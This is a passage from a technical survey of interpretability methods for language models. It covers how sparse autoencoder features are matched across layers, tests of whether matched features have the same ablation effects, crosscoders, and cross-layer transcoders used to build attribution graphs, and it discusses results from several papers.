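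One way to compare a feature at layer 5 with one at layer 20 is to take the tokens on which each feature is strongest and weight them by its activation. The model's layer 20 activations on these tokens give each feature a weighted cloud of points in the same space. The distance between the features is then the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total effort needed to move one cloud onto the other, where effort is weight times distance moved. This calculation doesn't use the direction in which either feature writes, so it doesn't matter if that direction drifts between layers. The features also don't have to share any tokens, as long as the model's layer 20 activations on their tokens are similar.

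Cao and colleagues report that this method beats both decoder-vector matching and a language model's judgement, for neighbouring and distant layers. However, it keeps only each feature's strongest examples. As Yun and colleagues' BERT direction for the word "left" illustrates, a feature for one sense of a word and a feature for all its senses could share their strongest examples but behave differently on the rest. Deleting the broader feature would then affect more text than the match suggests.

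### Training features to predict the next layer's

All of these methods look for correspondences between SAEs that were trained independently. The preprint *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) introduces a method, S2S, that trains for the correspondence instead. The encoder at layer $t$ turns the stream $h^{(t)}$ into a sparse list of features $z^{(t)}$, and the decoder uses those features to predict the stream one layer later, $\hat h^{(t+1)}$.

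Training has two phases. In the first, each layer keeps its 64 largest features and learns to predict the next layer's stream. The final layer learns to reproduce the model's output probabilities. In the second phase, each layer may keep only 32 features, and training proceeds backwards from the last layer. The next layer's encoder, now frozen, converts the predicted stream into features $\hat z^{(t+1)}$, and layer $t$ learns to minimise

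$$\left\|\hat z^{(t+1)}-z^{(t+1)}\right\|_2^2,$$

where $z^{(t+1)}$ are the features that the same encoder finds in the real stream. Each layer's features thus learn to predict features that already predict something further on.

Kaneko and colleagues trained S2S and seven baselines on eight models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B. The baselines included ordinary SAEs, SAEs trained to preserve the model's output ("end-to-end" SAEs), crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders. To measure correspondence, they multiplied each feature's decoder vector by the next layer's encoder weights, which gives the strength of the feature's link to every feature in the next layer. The "top-5 ratio" is the share of a feature's total link strength, ignoring signs, that goes to its five strongest links. S2S had the highest ratio on every model. In GPT-2 Large, the ratio was 0.545 for S2S, 0.374 for crosscoders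 and 0.231 for ordinary SAEs.

The measure overlaps with S2S's training objective, as Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge, so the controls matter more than the ranking. The results below are averages over the eight models. The $R^2$ column gives the share of variation in the next layer's feature scores (taken before the weaker ones are set to zero) that a linear map can predict. Output divergence is the KL divergence, which measures how far the output probabilities move when the prediction replaces the real stream.

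| Variant | Top-5 ratio | $R^2$ | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream copied unchanged to the next layer | – | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| Features mapped straight to features | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
| S2S | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

Copying the stream reaches an $R^2$ of 0.323 without any learned correspondence. Ordinary SAEs scored between 0.287 and 0.325 across the eight models, so the agreement between their neighbouring layers may reflect little more than how slowly the stream changes. Concentrated links can also be misleading. The learned matrix in the second row, which maps features directly to features without decoding into the stream, had the most concentrated links but predicted no better than copying.

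Another control on GPT-2 Large trained a copy of the first-phase model for the same number of extra updates but kept the stream as the target. The copy's top-5 ratio was only 0.314, so the gain comes from predicting features rather than from longer training. Sharing one encoder across all layers gave the worst correspondence, which fits the evidence that a concept's direction changes with depth.

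Kaneko and colleagues treat ablation as part of their independent evidence. They zeroed the one, two, four or eight most active features at a layer and measured how much further the output probabilities moved. The average increase was 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs, the closest competitor, although end-to-end SAEs did better on Pythia-160M. In GPT-2 Large, ablating the most active features had 1.52 times the effect of ablating other features matched for activation strength, compared with 1.37 times for end-to-end SAEs. This is good evidence that the most active S2S features matter to the output, but it doesn't directly test the links, because they never ablated a feature and its successor to see whether the two do the same thing.

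In GPT-2 Large, chains made by following the strongest link from each layer to the next often branch. A feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" had one clear successor at each step from layer 14 to layer 17, though the strongest link held only 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27 of the total strength. A feature for reported speech split into one for what was said and one for who said it, and these two links held 0.22 and 0.18 of the total. Two attribution features merged, and a feature for local syntax faded as its strongest link fell from 0.17 to 0.07. In a small check on 50 features per method, a language model judged that a feature and its strongest successor expressed the same concept in 72% of cases for S2S, 48% for end-to-end SAEs and 2% for random pairs.

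### Splits and random seeds

Methods that match each feature to a single partner fail when a feature splits, and Suvorikova and colleagues quantify the failure. Suppose one SAE has a feature for French, and another has separate features for French news and French fiction, all three with the same decoder vector. Suppose also that news accounts for 64% of the French feature's energy (its average squared activation) and fiction for 36%. The decoder cosine is 1 for both parts. The activity similarity $\rho$ is the square root of each part's share, so it is 0.8 for news and 0.6 for fiction. A one-to-one method that compares activity would choose the news feature, and deleting only that feature would leave the French signal intact in fiction.

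Their remedy replaces the list of pairs with a table of shares. The method distributes each feature's share of the first dictionary's energy over the features of the second at the lowest total cost, while giving each feature in the second dictionary exactly its own share. In the example, 64% of the French feature's energy goes to the news feature and 36% to the fiction feature. The table also shows absorption, because the part of a "starts with S" feature's energy that falls on "short" goes to the feature that has absorbed that word.

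These clean results hold when the calculation includes only the features involved in the split or absorption. In a full dictionary, thousands of other features compete for the same shares. Suvorikova and colleagues compare only SAEs trained at the same place in a model, but the activity cost would also work between layers, since it requires only that both SAEs process the same tokens.

SAEs trained on the same layer with different random seeds learn partly different features, which makes a failed match between layers hard to interpret. If a feature at layer 12 has no partner at layer 13, the model may have stopped using it, or the layer-13 SAE may not have learned it. The main experiments for SAE Match and the flow graphs use one SAE per location, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Matching two seeds of the same layer first would show how much mismatch to expect from the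 seed alone, much as Henry's split-half estimate did for concept directions.

### Whether matched features have matched effects

A match is useful for editing if deleting either feature changes the output in the same way. The earlier example of French tokens meets this condition because removing $(1,0)$ after layer 5 and removing $(1,3)$ after layer 6 leave the stream in the same state, although the cosine between the two directions is only 0.32.

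The opposite also happens: features can have nearly the same direction and different effects. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly and still contain features whose decoder similarity with a feature of another SAE is 1 and whose activity similarity is 0. They then consider the case where the later layers act as a fixed linear map $J$ from activations to output. The similarity between the effects of removing features $j$ and $k$ is then

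$$\rho(j,k)\cdot\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k),$$

which can never exceed $\rho(j,k)$. Features that are active on different tokens cannot have similar effects, however well their directions agree. The same limit would apply to features at two layers, each with its own linear map to the output. Real later layers are not linear, so the formula is an approximation that works best for small edits.

In the preprint *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) measured the effects directly. The study compared SAEs trained from different seeds at one layer of a vision model, so its percentages may not hold for matches between layers of a language model. Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, using the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, and sampled 128 features from each SAE. Li then used the Hungarian method to match the features of every two SAEs one to one, maximizing the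 total cosine similarity between their decoder vectors. This gave each sampled feature one partner in each of the other four SAEs, for a total of 2,560 feature pairs per setting.

For each pair, Li ablated the first feature and recorded the change $\delta$ in the encoder's output, then separately ablated its match and recorded the change $\delta'$. The pair passes if

$$\frac{\sum\|\delta'-\delta\|^2}{\sum\|\delta\|^2}\le 0.25,$$

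summed over 500 images that played no part in training. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the size just passes.

At layer 6 of DINOv2, 12% of pairs passed, compared with 41% at layer 11 of SigLIP and 70% at layer 11 of DINOv2 with a smaller SAE. Doubling the tolerance to 0.5 raised the 12% only to 16%, so most failures in that setting were not near misses. The test is also hard to pass by chance. None of the 3,200 pairs per setting passed when the second SAE had random decoder directions, and none passed when Li shuffled the matches among trained features.

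A high cosine between two features' weights looks necessary for the pair to pass in these models, but it isn't enough. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 512 pairs had a cosine above 0.7 for both their decoder vectors and their encoder weights, and 208 of them failed. In all three settings, no pair below that level passed.

Li gives a formula that explains many of the failures. If $c$ is the cosine of the two decoder vectors, $\rho$ the similarity of their activity and $r$ the ratio of their activation strengths, then the relative difference between what the two features add at the edited layer is

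$$1+r^2-2rc\rho.$$

With equal strengths and $c=\rho=0.95$, the formula gives 0.195, within the tolerance. Lowering only the activity similarity to 0.6 raises the result to 0.86. When Li used the formula to predict which pairs would pass, it was wrong on 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on the two cosines. Li added the formula after seeing the main results, but it also predicted better than the cosine rule on new images and on a second sample of features.

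Two edits that nearly agree at the edited layer can still produce different outputs. One pair differed by only 0.178 at that layer, but the later layers magnified the difference to 0.451 at the output. The pair remained on the failing side in a third set of images.

Splitting accounts for few of the failures. Li tried replacing the first feature with up to eight features of the second SAE, and then with a weighted sum of all of them. The weighted sum raised the number of passing pairs from 1,790 to 1,852 in the best setting and from 304 to 345 in the worst. Most features without a good single match had no good combination of matches either. The SAEs at layer 6 of DINOv2 were also unusually dense, with 552 features active at a time, which may be one reason so few of their features recurred.

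Between layers the same test would be harder to pass, because ablating a feature after layer 12 changes what layer 13 computes from it, while ablating its match after layer 13 leaves in place whatever layer 13 has already written along other directions. In their deactivation tests, Laptev and colleagues track the effect of an edit only as far as the next feature in the chain. Li reports that Cao and colleagues also check each cross-layer match by replacing one feature with the other. Comparing the effects of the two ablations at the output, with seeds at the same layer as a baseline, would show how far a matched pair can serve as one target for an edit.

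## Crosscoders, which learn one set of features for many layers

When SAEs are trained separately on two layers, one may learn a feature that the other doesn't, leaving matching methods nothing to pair it with. A crosscoder avoids this by learning a single set of features from all the layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They call their results preliminary and ask readers to treat the note like a talk at a lab meeting.

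### One activation and a decoder vector for each layer

A crosscoder reads a token's residual stream at every layer. Each layer has its own encoder, and the crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together before applying the nonlinear function. Every feature therefore has one activation per token, however many layers there are. Each layer also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that layer's stream from the shared activations:

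$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell}W_{\text{in}}^{\ell}h_\ell+b_{\text{in}}\Big),\qquad \hat h_\ell=W_{\text{out}}^{\ell}\,z+b_{\text{out}}^{\ell}.$$

In the earlier example, French tokens carry $(1,0)$ after layer 5 and $(1,3)$ after layer 6. A crosscoder can represent both with one French feature whose decoder vector is $(1,0)$ at layer 5 and $(1,3)$ at layer 6. The directions can differ because the crosscoder matches features across layers by the inputs they are active on.

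If $d_i^\ell$ is the decoder vector of feature $i$ at layer $\ell$, training minimises

$$\sum_\ell\|h_\ell-\hat h_\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i\sum_\ell\|d_i^\ell\|.$$

The first term is an SAE's reconstruction error, summed over layers. The second multiplies each feature's activation by the total length of its decoder vectors. An ordinary SAE usually keeps these vectors at length one, but in a crosscoder their lengths have to vary because they measure how strongly the feature is present at each layer. If the penalty left out these lengths, training could reduce it by shrinking the activations and lengthening the vectors to compensate.

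The lengths could also be combined by treating all of a feature's decoder vectors as one long vector and taking its length, $\sqrt{\sum_\ell\|d_i^\ell\|^2}$. Lindsey and colleagues preferred the plain sum for two reasons. The first is that it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs. The French feature's decoder vectors have lengths 1 and 3.16, so with an activation of 1 its penalty is 4.16. Two SAEs with decoder vectors of length 1 would need activations of 1 and 3.16, giving the same total penalty. With the square-root version, the crosscoder's penalty would be only 3.32, lower than that of the separate SAEs because the feature is spread over two layers.

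The other reason is that the sum is better at showing where a feature is absent. Suppose a feature has length 3.16 at layer 6. Giving it a length of 0.1 at layer 5 raises the sum by 0.1 but raises the square root by less than 0.002, so under the square root, small, unneeded vectors would survive at many layers. If neither concern matters, the square root has the advantage of a better tradeoff between reconstruction error and the number of features active across the whole model.

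### Why one feature might span several layers

Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons to expect features that span layers. The first is that several layers may compute a feature jointly. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so two neighbouring layers act almost like parallel branches, except that the second also receives the first's output. If a model has more layers than a computation has steps, it could split one step between two layers, each adding part of the result. Lindsey and colleagues call this cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on either layer's output would find only part of the feature, and deleting that part would leave the other layer's contribution in place.

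The second reason is that once a layer writes a feature into the stream, the feature may stay there for many layers, and separate SAEs will learn it again at each one. In the note's hypothetical example, features 1 and 2 are present at layer $L$. The MLPs at layers $L+2$ and $L+3$ combine them into feature 3, which is active when both are, and all three are still present at layer $L+4$. Features 1 and 2 each appear at five layers and feature 3 at three, so per-layer SAEs need 13 features for three concepts.

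A causal graph is similarly redundant. Ten arrows show features persisting from one layer to the next, and four more show features 1 and 2 producing feature 3 at two stages. An ideal crosscoder would reduce the graph to three features, with arrows from the first two to the third.

This simplification can hide steps in the model's computation. Suppose a feature at layer 10 depends on a feature at layer 1. Some crosscoders let a researcher attribute the layer 10 feature directly to the layer 1 feature, without tracing SAE features through the layers between. But one of those layers may have rewritten the signal or added to it, and someone planning an edit needs to know that. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal description probably differs from what the model does.

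### Which layers a feature may read

The equations above describe an acausal crosscoder, so called because its features may read later layers in order to reconstruct earlier ones. The other variants restrict what a feature reads and predicts. These are the forms that Lindsey and colleagues tried:

| Variant | A feature reads | A feature predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Acausal | The stream at every layer | The stream at every layer |
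| Weakly causal | The stream at one layer | The stream at that layer and all later ones |
| Strictly causal | The stream at one layer | The MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones |

An acausal crosscoder can summarise which activations occur together across layers, but it is a poor guide to the order in which the model computes them. Suppose a model recognises sarcasm only at layer 15. The crosscoder could compute a sarcasm feature from layer 15's activations and still give it a decoder vector at layer 3, because sarcastic sentences use somewhat different words and so have a different average activation there. The vector at layer 3 would not mean that the model had recognised sarcasm by that layer. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend acausal crosscoders for studying relationships between features after the fact.

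In a weakly causal crosscoder, a feature's activation depends only on information available at the layer the feature reads. The feature's decoder vectors for later layers still combine what stays in the residual stream from that layer with what later layers write. A strictly causal crosscoder, also called a cross-layer transcoder, leaves out what stays in the stream by predicting only new MLP outputs, so it comes closer to describing the model's computation.

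A strictly causal crosscoder cannot capture what attention computes, because each feature is computed from only one token position. One option Lindsey and colleagues consider is to fix the attention weights at their values for a given prompt, which makes the movement of information between positions linear.

### The 18-layer experiment

To see whether real features span layers, Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder on all the residual stream layers of an 18-layer model and compared it with 18 SAEs, one for each layer. They rescaled each layer's activations so that every layer counted about equally in the loss, and used the same sparsity coefficient for both methods. For each training compute budget, they searched for the best number of features and training steps.

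The crosscoder had a much lower loss than the SAEs when the total number of features was the same, so much of what the SAEs had learned must have been redundant between layers. But training a crosscoder with 10,000 features takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs with 10,000 features each, or 180,000 features in total. At large compute budgets, the crosscoder needed about twice as much computation as the SAEs to reach the same loss.

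The crosscoder had a clearer advantage in needing fewer active features to describe a token across all layers. This is partly due to how features are counted, since a feature that persists through the model counts once in a crosscoder and up to 18 times in separate SAEs. Clustering SAE features by their activity might reduce the count similarly, but Lindsey and colleagues expect that to be difficult because of the randomness in SAE training.

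They also tried designs that need less compute. When they limited each feature to a window of neighbouring layers, the loss improved steadily as the window widened, and no width gave most of the benefit for little of the compute. Weakly causal crosscoders used training compute slightly less efficiently than SAEs and slightly more efficiently than the acausal crosscoder, but they needed three to four times as many features as the acausal crosscoder to perform as well.

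Most features in the acausal crosscoder had their longest decoder vector at one layer and shorter ones before and after it. The length sometimes dropped suddenly but more often decreased gradually, and many features kept a substantial length at most or all layers. This pattern fits cross-layer superposition, but it would also appear if one layer produced a feature and the next amplified it.

The directions of the decoder vectors varied more from feature to feature. Some were fairly stable wherever the feature was strong, some changed about as fast as the feature faded, and some changed rapidly even though the feature persisted through the whole model. Directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they drifted substantially even at layers where the vectors remained long.

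This is more direct evidence of feature drift than Henry's differences in means, because each set of decoder vectors belongs to one learned feature. However, the single activation scales all of a feature's decoder vectors together, so the feature's relative strength across layers is the same on every token. Lawson and colleagues found that features in their shared SAE were active at different layers on different tokens. If a concept appears early on some tokens and late on others, a crosscoder would need several features to represent it.

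A separate crosscoder suggests one source of the drift. Its features are computed from the stream just before an MLP and used to reconstruct both that stream and the MLP's output. They fell into three clear groups: those found only before the MLP, those found only in its output, and those found in both. For the shared features, the directions before and after the MLP were, on average, positively but fairly weakly related, with wide variation. MLPs seem to pass on many features but write them in a new direction, like the neuron in the French example.

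Some output-only features were more abstract than the features that activated them. One activated on words for uniqueness, such as "special" and "exceptional", and its strongest inputs came from features for the individual words.

### Which layers a feature depends on

A long decoder vector at a layer shows that the crosscoder uses the feature to rebuild that layer, but not that the feature's activation depends on it. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, a preprint from May 2026, measured this dependence separately. They set one layer's input to the crosscoder to zero, left the other layers alone, and recorded the relative change in each feature's activation. If $S_i^\ell$ is the average change in feature $i$ when layer $\ell$ is missing, the feature's functional coherence is

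$$c_i=\frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell}.$$

With eight layers, coherence ranges from 1, when only one layer matters, to 8, when all matter equally. A feature that loses 80% of its activation without layer 5, 20% without layer 6 and nothing without any other layer has a coherence of $(0.8+0.2)/0.8=1.25$. The norm coherence is the same ratio calculated from the lengths of the decoder vectors.

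In ordinary crosscoders trained on eight layers of Pythia-410M, average norm coherence was above 7 but average functional coherence was about 2. The features wrote to nearly all the layers but depended mainly on one or two. Demou and colleagues conclude that crosscoders mostly fail to learn cross-layer features, and propose two changes.

The first is to factorise the weights. An ordinary crosscoder learns each layer's encoder and decoder independently. Let $E_{ji\ell}$ be the encoder weight from coordinate $j$ of the stream at layer $\ell$ to feature $i$. The simpler of the two factorisations they tried sets

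$$E_{ji\ell}=\sum_{r=1}^{R}A_{jr}B_{ir}C_{\ell r}.$$

Each $r$ combines a direction in the stream, a list of weights over features and a pattern over layers. All features share the same $R$ directions and layer patterns, so training that changes a feature's weights at one layer tends to change them at others too. The main results use a "tensor ring", which replaces the single numbers in each product with small matrices, so a layer pattern can act differently for different features. The decoder has its own factorisation of the same kind.

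The second change is to mask layers at random during training. For each token, each layer's input to the encoder is set to zero with probability $p$, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all layers. With $p=0.05$ and eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer masked. A feature that reads only one layer disappears whenever that layer is masked, so training favours features that can be recovered from several layers. Masking and factorisation together roughly doubled functional coherence, but neither had much effect alone.

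Demou and colleagues tested both changes on eight middle layers of four models. Every dictionary had 16,384 features, with an average of 64 active per token, and the factorised crosscoders had about as many parameters as the ordinary ones. One test picks the single feature that best separates two classes of text, such as news topics or programming languages, and measures its F1 score on new examples. The scores below are averages over six datasets, in percent:

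| Model | SAE | Crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The changes also reduced the crosscoders' reconstruction error by 25% to 50%, although SAEs still had a lower error on Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini judged features from the tokens that activated them most. By its judgments, the factorised and masked crosscoders had between 3 and 13 times as many features with a shared meaning as ordinary ones. On Gemma 2 2B, the number rose from 405 to 3,319. The features with the highest functional coherence included one for US states and cities and one for verbs of advocacy. The features with the lowest coherence marked digits or punctuation.

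Factorisation alone gave the best F1 on every model, and on Pythia-410M it left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking, which spreads each feature's dependence over more layers, lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points, so the improvement in F1 doesn't come from features that depend on more layers. The judge compared ordinary crosscoders only with the version that had both changes, so its counts don't show which change helped. All the main results come from a single training run for each model and variant.

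The ordinary crosscoders in this test performed worse relative to SAEs than the one in the 18-layer experiment, but the two comparisons differ. Lindsey and colleagues held the total number of features fixed across layers. Demou and colleagues gave a crosscoder for eight layers the same dictionary size as an SAE for one layer. Their crosscoders also had no penalty on decoder length, which may be why the lengths spread so evenly over the layers, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that most features peak at one layer.

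Low functional coherence is also weaker evidence of failure than Demou and colleagues suggest. If a feature persists through eight layers, an encoder can detect it by reading only one of them. The French feature could read only layer 5 and still reconstruct layers 5 and 6 perfectly. Its functional coherence would then be 1, as it is for every feature in a weakly causal crosscoder. The measure shows where the crosscoder reads a feature, but it doesn't show where the model's own later layers read the concept, which is what an edit depends on.

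### Layers that vary together

The main doubt about crosscoders is whether a shared activation reflects a causal connection between layers. The decoder is a regression. If a crosscoder had one feature and no penalty, the best decoder vector at layer $\ell$ would be

$$d^\ell=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h_\ell,z)}{\mathrm{Var}(z)}.$$

This vector is nonzero at any layer whose activations vary with the feature, whatever the reason. In the French example, the neuron in layer 6 was active because it read the vector $(1,0)$ that layer 5 had added to the stream. If layer 6 instead detected French from the words themselves, without using this vector, the activations on ordinary text would be identical, and so would the crosscoder. But projecting out $(1,0)$ after layer 5 would then leave $(0,3)$ after layer 6, whereas in the original example it would remove the French signal completely.

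Restricting the crosscoder to causal order does not solve this. A weakly causal feature that reads layer 5 would still have the decoder vector $(1,3)$ at layer 6 in both versions. The restriction guarantees only that the feature's activation is computed from information available at layer 5. To tell the two versions apart, a researcher has to change the activation at layer 5 and measure the effect on layer 6.

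Kaneko and colleagues similarly criticise crosscoders because their training never requires the features at one layer to predict those at the next. In the paper's comparison, crosscoders still ranked second to S2S in how concentrated the links between neighbouring layers were, on all three GPT-2 models and Pythia-160M. But the researchers note that their measure captures potential linear coupling rather than exact causal contribution.

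The preprint *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to measure how far a crosscoder is from explaining the computation. The crosscoder gives an approximation of the stream before a layer and another of the stream after it. If its features captured what the layer does, passing the first approximation through the model's own layer, $f_\ell$, would produce the second. The gap is

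$$\big\|f_\ell(W_{\text{out}}^{\ell-1}z)-W_{\text{out}}^{\ell}z\big\|.$$

The study used an acausal crosscoder trained on 17 points inside a small model that writes children's stories, and tried to bound the model's error with this quantity. The errors were too large to give a useful bound for the whole model.

Part of the gap arises because MLP neurons respond to several features together. In an ordinary crosscoder, the feature with the largest effect on a neuron supplied, on average, 30% of the neuron's total input from features. Keeping only that feature at each neuron in the second layer retained just 10% of the performance that the full set of features recovered. A layer's response to a concept can therefore depend on which other features are active. A decoder vector cannot represent this dependence, because it adds the same direction whenever its feature is active.

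Penalizing the smaller inputs during training raised the 10% figure to 63%. It could also raise the leading feature's share of the input from 30% to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy, so some of the mixing comes from the choice of dictionary, not the model. The study gives an explicit formula for these interactions only in MLPs, so how much of the gap comes from attention is still unknown.

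## Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

A crosscoder's decoder vectors show which activations vary together across layers, but not whether one layer computed its output from another's. A transcoder comes closer to capturing the computation because it is trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace how features influence one another through the MLPs.

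A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE. For an MLP that receives the vector $x$,

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

An SAE is trained to make $\hat y$ match $x$ itself, whereas a transcoder is trained to make it match the MLP's output. A transcoder therefore makes it much easier to follow a feature through a layer. With an SAE on each side of an MLP, a feature on one side affects a feature on the other through thousands of neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in the input. A transcoder replaces those neurons with a few active features, each of which adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation.

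### One encoder and many decoders

An ordinary transcoder covers one layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which is the strictly causal form of crosscoder, lets a feature write to later MLPs as well. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, work from Anthropic, define it as follows. The features at layer $s$ read the residual stream $x^s$, and the reconstruction of the MLP output $y^\ell$ adds up contributions from the features of layer $\ell$ and all earlier layers:

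$$a^s=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^s x^s),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{s=1}^{\ell}W_{\text{dec}}^{s\to\ell}a^s.$$

JumpReLU sets a value to zero if it is below a learned threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. In a model with 18 MLPs, a feature at layer 3 has 16 decoder vectors, one for each MLP from layer 3 to layer 18, and a feature at layer 18 has one.

Training minimises

$$\sum_\ell\|\hat y^\ell-y^\ell\|^2+\lambda\sum_s\sum_i\tanh\!\big(c\,\|d_i^s\|\,a_i^s\big),$$

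where $d_i^s$ is a single long vector made by joining all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ at layer $s$. The tanh function rises steeply and then levels off at 1, so the second term roughly counts the active features.

In the French example, if layer 5's MLP wrote $(1,0)$, one CLT feature at layer 5 can reproduce both MLP outputs with the decoder vectors $(1,0)$ for layer 5 and $(0,3)$ for layer 6. The crosscoder's vector for layer 6 was $(1,3)$ because it also included the $(1,0)$ already in the residual stream from layer 5.

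### Replacing the MLPs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They ran the 18-layer model with the CLT's reconstructions in place of every MLP output, computing attention as usual. With the largest CLT, this replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens, is probably higher. Errors accumulate with depth because each layer's features read a residual stream that contains errors from earlier layers.

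A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular prediction, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and hold both fixed at these values in the local model. They also add each reconstruction's error, $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$, back to it as a constant. The local model then reproduces every activation and logit exactly. The error terms would ensure this for any CLT, however bad, so the match is no evidence that the CLT has found the model's own mechanism.

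### How the effects of features add up

Once its attention pattern is fixed, an attention head is a linear map, because it multiplies the vectors at earlier tokens by constants. Normalisation becomes division by a constant. The only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold, so a feature's input before the threshold is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The contribution of feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

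$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t}(d_s^{\ell})^{\top}J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\,e_t.$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of feature $s$, $d_s^\ell$ is its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of feature $t$. The matrix $J$ carries a vector from one layer and token to another through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads.

Suppose a layer 1 feature has an activation of 2, and its decoder vectors for layers 1, 2 and 3 have dot products of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with the encoder vector of a layer 4 feature. If both features are on the same token and we ignore paths through attention heads, the first feature contributes $2\times(0.5+0.3+0.1)=1.8$ to the second feature's input. The decoder vector for layer 4 is not included, because the layer 4 feature reads the residual stream before that layer's MLP adds its output. If the token embedding contributes 0.4 and the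 error terms contribute $-0.2$, the layer 4 feature's total input is 2.0.

An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the error terms and the most likely output tokens, and its edges are the values $A_{s\to t}$. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the CLT does not model how the errors arise. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Their default setting cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

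### Tracing one graph

Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the 18-layer model predicts "basketball" with 65% confidence. Ameisen and colleagues grouped similar features by hand, which leaves a graph with these main edges:

| From | To | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The words "plays" and "sport" | Features for sport and for naming a sport | Activates them |
| Features for naming a sport | "basketball", "football" and other sports | Raises them all |
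| Features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities | Features for basketball | Activates them |
| Features for basketball | "basketball" | Raises it |
| Features for basketball | "football" | Lowers it |
| Features for Michael Jordan | "basketball" | Raises it directly |

The first two edges make the answer a sport, and the next three select basketball. Suppressing either the sport features or the Jordan features changed the answer a lot but changed the other group of features much less, as expected for two parallel routes. The last edge passes only through attention heads, so removing the basketball features would leave part of the link between Jordan and basketball in place.

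The graph doesn't show why the attention heads moved information from "Jordan" to the end of the prompt, since the method takes attention patterns as given. This can hide the most important step. For a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph links the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". It doesn't show the likely reason for that link, which is that attention heads attended to the token that had followed "Aunt" before.

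For the same reason, a graph of the ordinary run is a poor guide to compensation. It doesn't show the changes that may follow an ablation, such as heads attending to different tokens or inactive features switching on.

### How much the graphs explain

CLTs shorten the paths in attribution graphs. For an analogy about capital cities, the path from the prompt to the output had an average length of 2.3 with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders (a separate transcoder for each layer). Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of length 7 in which Copenhagen features activated one another in sequence. The CLT replaced all of them with features at layer 1.

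Ameisen and colleagues suggest that such chains arise because the residual stream grows longer with depth and normalisation divides by its length, so an early signal fades unless later layers keep amplifying it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, whereas a CLT can represent all the rounds with one feature.

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of a node's incoming influence that comes from anything other than error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt through features alone. These are the scores for one example, which asks for the next word after "Examiner interviews are available via":

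| | Completeness | Replacement | Influence on the output that starts at error nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 | 39% |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 63% |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the large gap in replacement must come mostly from path length. As a rough guide, a path of two steps that each keep 80% of the influence keeps 64% overall, while a path of four steps that each keep 78% keeps 37%. These scores are for a single prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues also found that switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT improved the scores averaged over many prompts more than any other change they made.

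The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5% with an average of 88 active features per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7% with 235 active features.

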